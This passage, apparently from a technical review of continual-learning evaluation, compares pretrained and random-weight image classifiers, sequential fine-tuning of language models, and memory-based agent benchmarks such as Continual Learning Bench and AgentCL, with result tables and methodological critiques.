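| ER-ACE | Random weights | 24.71 | 20.62 | 7.39 |
| RAPF | Pretrained | 71.54 | 81.65 | 79.52 |
| DualPrompt | Pretrained | 76.22 | 81.21 | 62.76 |
| L2P | Pretrained | 79.07 | 82.47 | 62.78 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | Pretrained | 79.42 | 76.68 | 86.59 |
| CodaPrompt | Pretrained | 81.73 | 84.42 | 68.87 |
| SD-LoRA | Pretrained | 82.78 | 88.72 | 75.34 |
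| InfLoRA | Pretrained | 82.96 | 80.33 | 67.36 |
| RanPAC | Pretrained | 88.14 | 84.09 | 69.70 |

On CIFAR-100, all 11 methods that started from random weights ended below 25%, while eight of the nine listed as pretrained ended between 71% and 88%. The ninth, the replay method OCM, reached 41.20%. The study lists OCM as using a ResNet-18, the same type of network as ER-ACE. OCM scored 2.12% on ImageNet-R, so it may not have started from pretrained weights.

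The gap is too large to come from the continual-learning methods themselves. The older methods mostly used ResNet-32, and the pretrained ViT-B/16 has about 185 times as many weights. One pass over CIFAR-100 in batches of ten is only 5,000 updates, too few to train a network from random weights. WA reached 51.62% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with many passes but 9.52% with one. The same change lowered L2P only from 82.85% to 79.07%, and RanPAC from 91.83% to 88.14%. These drops are approximate, because the two sets of runs may differ in the number of tasks and the buffer size.

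Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features matter more than the algorithms here. To measure how much an algorithm contributes, researchers would have to give EWC, iCaRL and the others the same pretrained network and add a nearest-mean classifier to the comparison. The single-pass table omits that classifier, although it needs only one pass. If its published 88.53% carried over to this study's pretrained weights, it would match RanPAC and beat the other seven pretrained methods, but the weights differ between studies.

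The pretrained methods don't all use the same network either. RAPF and MoE-Adapter4CL use CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions, and the other six use an ordinary ViT-B/16. The two CLIP methods ranked first and second of the eight on ImageNet-R, but fifth and last on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, which captioned web images probably cover better than collections of photographs do. Li and colleagues attribute the 24-point gap between MoE-Adapter4CL and DualPrompt on ImageNet-R to a difference in the robustness of the methods, but the two methods also use different networks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves.

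### Overlap between pretraining data and test classes

A pretrained network may already have learned the classes that a benchmark presents as new. Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-R each use 200 classes from ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet or on a larger dataset that includes its classes. Some test images in Tiny ImageNet may be smaller copies of photographs the network was trained on.

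LibContinual's results fit this explanation. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100. All 11 methods that started from random weights scored lower on Tiny ImageNet, while five of the eight pretrained methods scored higher. Image size could also contribute, since Tiny ImageNet's images are four times as large.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes can change how methods rank, even when they all start from the same network. It favours methods that keep the network frozen, because the pretrained features already separate those classes. Training the deeper layers can help more on classes the network has never seen.

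Researchers can check for overlap in several steps:

- Compare the class lists, including synonyms and broader categories, since a network that has learned 20 breeds of dog doesn't need to learn "dog".
- Search the pretraining images for near-copies of the test images by comparing their features.
- Run the nearest-mean classifier on the untouched network, and report its accuracy separately for classes that overlap and classes that don't.
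- Repeat the comparison with a network whose pretraining left out the test classes.

The last step requires new pretraining, so it is practical mainly for small networks. Van de Ven and colleagues did something similar when they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the different classes of CIFAR-100. When the pretraining data is secret, as it is for many large models, researchers can only use the third step or build tests from material newer than the model.

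### Fine-tuning language models in sequence

Several papers on language models use the same three benchmarks. Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, describe them:

- The standard benchmark has five text-classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and reviews by rating.
- A longer sequence has 15 tasks, including those five and nine others from two collections of language-understanding tests.
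- SuperNI covers dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis, with 1,000 training examples per task.

The scores are accuracy for classification tasks and Rouge-L for the others. Rouge-L measures overlap with a reference text. The joint-training oracle here is a multi-task run.

Qiao and Mahdavi introduce SLAO, which keeps a single LoRA pair for all tasks. After fine-tuning on task $i$, it keeps the new $A$ and moves the stored $B$ part of the way towards the new one:

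$$B_{\text{merged}}\leftarrow B_{\text{merged}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{i}}\,(B_{\text{new}}-B_{\text{merged}})$$

For example, after the fourth task the stored matrix moves half the distance. The table compares SLAO with several alternatives on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights. O-LoRA freezes one LoRA pair per task and keeps new pairs from overlapping with old ones. MagMax merges updates by keeping the largest change to each weight. SAPT-LoRA keeps every task's pair and replays generated examples of earlier tasks. Each figure is an average over two or three task orders.

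| Method | Standard, 5 tasks | 15 tasks | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential LoRA | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| InfLoRA | 79.6 | 69.8 | 19.3 |
| MagMax | 80.3 | 73.4 | 11.2 |
| SLAO | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| SAPT-LoRA | 81.1 | 81.9 | 50.9 |
| Joint multi-task run | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

SAPT-LoRA, which uses replay, scored highest on all three benchmarks and beat the joint run each time, by 5.7 points on SuperNI. This doesn't show that replay is better than training on all the data, because SAPT-LoRA keeps separate weights for each task, while the joint run trains a single model. A joint run with the same added weights would be a fairer reference. Among the methods without replay, the ranking depends on the benchmark. MagMax is close behind SLAO on the standard benchmark, but on SuperNI it has the lowest score of all 13 methods, 11 points below naive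 training.

The standard benchmark is too easy to give a reliable ranking of methods. Naive training ends only 4.9 points below the joint run, while its score varies by 5.1 points across three task orders. SAPT-LoRA closed 126% of the gap between naive training and the joint run in the first order, but only 12% in the third. SLAO closed 89% and 80% in those two orders, and beat SAPT-LoRA by 1.7 points in the third. The news and review datasets are both older than the model, so some of their texts may have been in its pretraining data. The paper's main table omits the model's scores before fine-tuning, which would show how much of each final score the model already had.

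Yao and colleagues report that their phone-app agent, built on a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, got 50.73% of steps right before any fine-tuning. Their comparison also includes a penalty on changes in the model's outputs and replay of 5% of the earlier data. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers, reinforces the better ones and applies the same kind of penalty.

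| Training | 3 billion weights | 0.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential imitation | 76.90 | 72.66 |
| Imitation with 5% replay | 79.80 | 74.56 |
| Imitation with output penalty | 80.84 | 75.59 |
| GRPO | 81.53 | 76.57 |
| Joint imitation | 83.48 | 79.69 |

Here the regularisation method beats replay with both models, whereas replay wins in the class-incremental results on images. All seven tasks use the same taps, swipes and text inputs, so the agent never has to tell apart classes from different tasks, which is where regularisation fails.

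Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting, but they ran GRPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and ordinary imitation at $10^{-5}$. Smaller steps alone keep a model closer to its starting weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The study also doesn't give the methods a common compute budget, even though GRPO samples eight answers for each input.

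Model size can also change the benefit of replay. In the MIITA study, Li and colleagues gave every method a memory budget equal to 1% of the training data's size. CT0 and FOREVER replay stored examples during fine-tuning. DKVB confines each update to a few entries of a lookup table. MIITA keeps the model frozen and stores short numerical corrections, which it temporarily adds to the model's internal values when a similar question arrives. The table shows SuperNI scores for two sizes of the language model Qwen3.

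| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential LoRA | 31.24 | 34.17 |
| CT0 (replay) | 30.43 | 42.68 |
| FOREVER (replay) | 32.82 | 44.00 |
| DKVB | 37.89 | 44.76 |
| MIITA | 40.58 | 48.21 |

Replay added 8.5 to 9.8 points to the larger model but at most 1.6 to the smaller one. With practically unlimited memory, FOREVER became the strongest of the memory-based methods even on the smaller model, so the conclusion against replay holds only when memory is tightly limited.

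The MIITA study has no joint-training run, and a reader can't use one from another paper instead. The study's score of 48.21 on SuperNI is higher than the multi-task score of 45.2 in Qiao and Mahdavi's table, but that score came from a different model. Scores for naive training differ by 11.6 points between the two papers, more than most methods gain over it.

### Forgetting skills learned in pretraining

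The accuracy matrix has no just-after-learning entry for a skill from pretraining, since no task in the sequence taught it. The natural starting point is the score of the model before its first update, which amounts to adding a row 0 to the matrix. For a test $j$ of a skill outside the sequence, forgetting is then

$$F^{\text{pre}}_j=R_{0,j}-R_{T,j}$$

Suppose a language model scores 70% on a mathematics test. It scores 58% after fine-tuning on five customer-service tasks in sequence, or 61% if it is fine-tuned on the same tasks jointly instead. The sequential run loses 12 points and the joint run loses nine, so only three of the 12 come from training in sequence. The upper reference here has to be the model before fine-tuning, because the joint run has no mathematics data either. ContinualDrive used the deployed planner as its upper reference in the same way.

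None of the three language-model comparisons above reports such a test in its main results. Their forgetting figures cover only the tasks in the sequence, so a method could score well on those and still leave the model worse at other tasks. The omission probably matters most for methods that update all the weights, and least for methods that freeze the original weights and can switch their additions off.

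### Continual Learning Bench: the same system without memory

Many of the strongest language models are available only through their developers' services, so outside researchers can't retrain them or run a joint-training oracle. Such a model can still improve over a sequence of tasks if the program around it stores notes or past conversations and feeds them back as input. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares each such system with a copy of itself that starts every problem with no memory of the earlier ones.

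If $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

This measure has the same form as the share of the gap closed, but it replaces naive training with the memoryless copy and the oracle with the maximum reward. Using the same system in both runs cancels out the model's general ability and any advantage from having seen similar problems in pretraining.

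The benchmark has six sequences totaling 301 problems, from software repairs and sales forecasts to poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose table and column names are deliberately obscure. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries on later questions, until a migration halfway through changes part of the database.

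Asawa and colleagues accept a sequence of problems only if a new system starts well below the maximum, the problems share a hidden structure, and earlier problems give useful information about later ones. To deal with pretraining overlap at the design stage, they also require that general training can't reveal this structure. Two or three experts in the field then review each sequence.

Results for almost every system are averages of five runs per sequence. The table groups seven of the 12 systems by model. "Full history" keeps the whole conversation in the model's input. In the notepad system, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code is a commercial coding agent that condenses long conversations. Reward is scaled so that GPT-5.4 without memory scores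 0 and the maximum is 100.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
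| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. The rewards support this, but Mem0 gained as much as full history with the same model, and the 95% intervals overlap for most of the smaller gaps. Keeping the full history resembles plain replay with all past data stored, which also beat more elaborate methods when storage didn't count against a method. Keeping everything becomes impossible once the history exceeds the model's input limit, and these sequences have at most 120 problems.

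Gain and reward can rank systems differently because each system has its own baseline. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, and memory raises one system's average reward from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.6 to 0.76. The gains are 50% and 40%, although the second system earns more both with and without memory. The notepad system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a milder case. Its gain is fairly high, but its reward is barely above that of GPT-5.4 without memory.

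Asawa and colleagues also divide gain into stability and plasticity. They measure stability as the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, and plasticity as the gain on the problems that follow. Full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity, and ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability. This stability score measures how well old experience carries over to a changed environment, but it doesn't measure how well the system would do if the old environment came back.

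The leaderboard for the benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists the same 12 systems at the same costs as the paper but with different scores. The notepad system with GPT-5.4 has a gain of 15.6%, twice the paper's figure. Mem0's gain is 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for full history with the same model, whereas the two were nearly tied in the paper. The matching costs suggest that the same runs were scored differently. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 appear on Snorkel AI's other leaderboards but not on this one, so the results cover models from the first half of 2026.

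### AgentCL: controlling how tasks are related

Memory can help only if earlier problems contain something that later ones can use. Otherwise, every memory system should have a gain near zero, and the ranking will reflect noise. *AgentCL*, a June 2026 benchmark by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, therefore includes two kinds of stream. In controlled streams, later tasks are designed to reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. Naive streams place tasks in sequence without ensuring that anything carries over.

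In tests of memory systems for coding, research and language tasks, naive streams barely distinguished the designs, while controlled streams showed clearer differences in plasticity. On naive streams and on separate tasks outside the stream, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made the agent worse. A benchmark with only controlled streams would miss that harm, and using naive streams alone would suggest that the choice of memory system hardly matters.

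*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measures the harm directly. Its benchmark has 12 rounds of code repair, with recurring task families and fixed hidden tests. The tests measure gains on the current family and effects on the others, much as the columns of an accuracy matrix do. The researchers kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill that helped its own family improved or reduced overall performance.

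Newer benchmarks also specify what knowledge carries over between tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links the assignments in each of its 120 five-step sequences through five forms of transferable knowledge. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research and separately measures how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

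### What is lost without a joint reference

These agent benchmarks use the memoryless copy as the lower reference, but they have no equivalent of the oracle. The maximum reward is a poor substitute because a learner may be unable to reach it. In one sequence of Continual Learning Bench, an agent reads 90 radio scans and reports which parts of a frequency band are in use. The scoring counts all 13 channels from the first scan, although some are almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans. Even a perfect learner would therefore score below the maximum, so a gain of 25% may be a larger share of the achievable gain than it appears.

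A low gain is also hard to interpret. No tested system learned much from the clinical-study sequence, which required estimating patient survival from studies with inconsistent definitions. Experts judged the hidden structure learnable, but no run has confirmed this. A high score from a joint-training oracle would show that the information was there and the learner had missed it, while a low score would point to a problem with the task or the model.

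Researchers can build upper references for parts of a system without retraining. Li and colleagues compared MIITA's retrieval step with a version that used the correct answers to choose which stored corrections to apply. On SuperNI with the smaller Qwen3 model, random retrieval scored 28.85, MIITA 40.58 and the version with the answers 47.29. Better retrieval could therefore add at most about seven points, but the test doesn't show what better stored corrections could add.

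For a whole agent, a closer equivalent of joint training would be to describe the hidden structure in the model's input from the start and run the sequence again. This would measure how well the model performs when it is told the structure. Another option is to let the agent complete the sequence, keep its memory, and test it on new problems from the same environment, which would measure how well it performs with experience of every stage. Neither result would be a true upper bound, since a model may use a written description badly or fill its memory with wrong conclusions. If the new test were as long as the original, either option would roughly double the cost of a comparison, adding $14 to $63 per run for the systems in the table.
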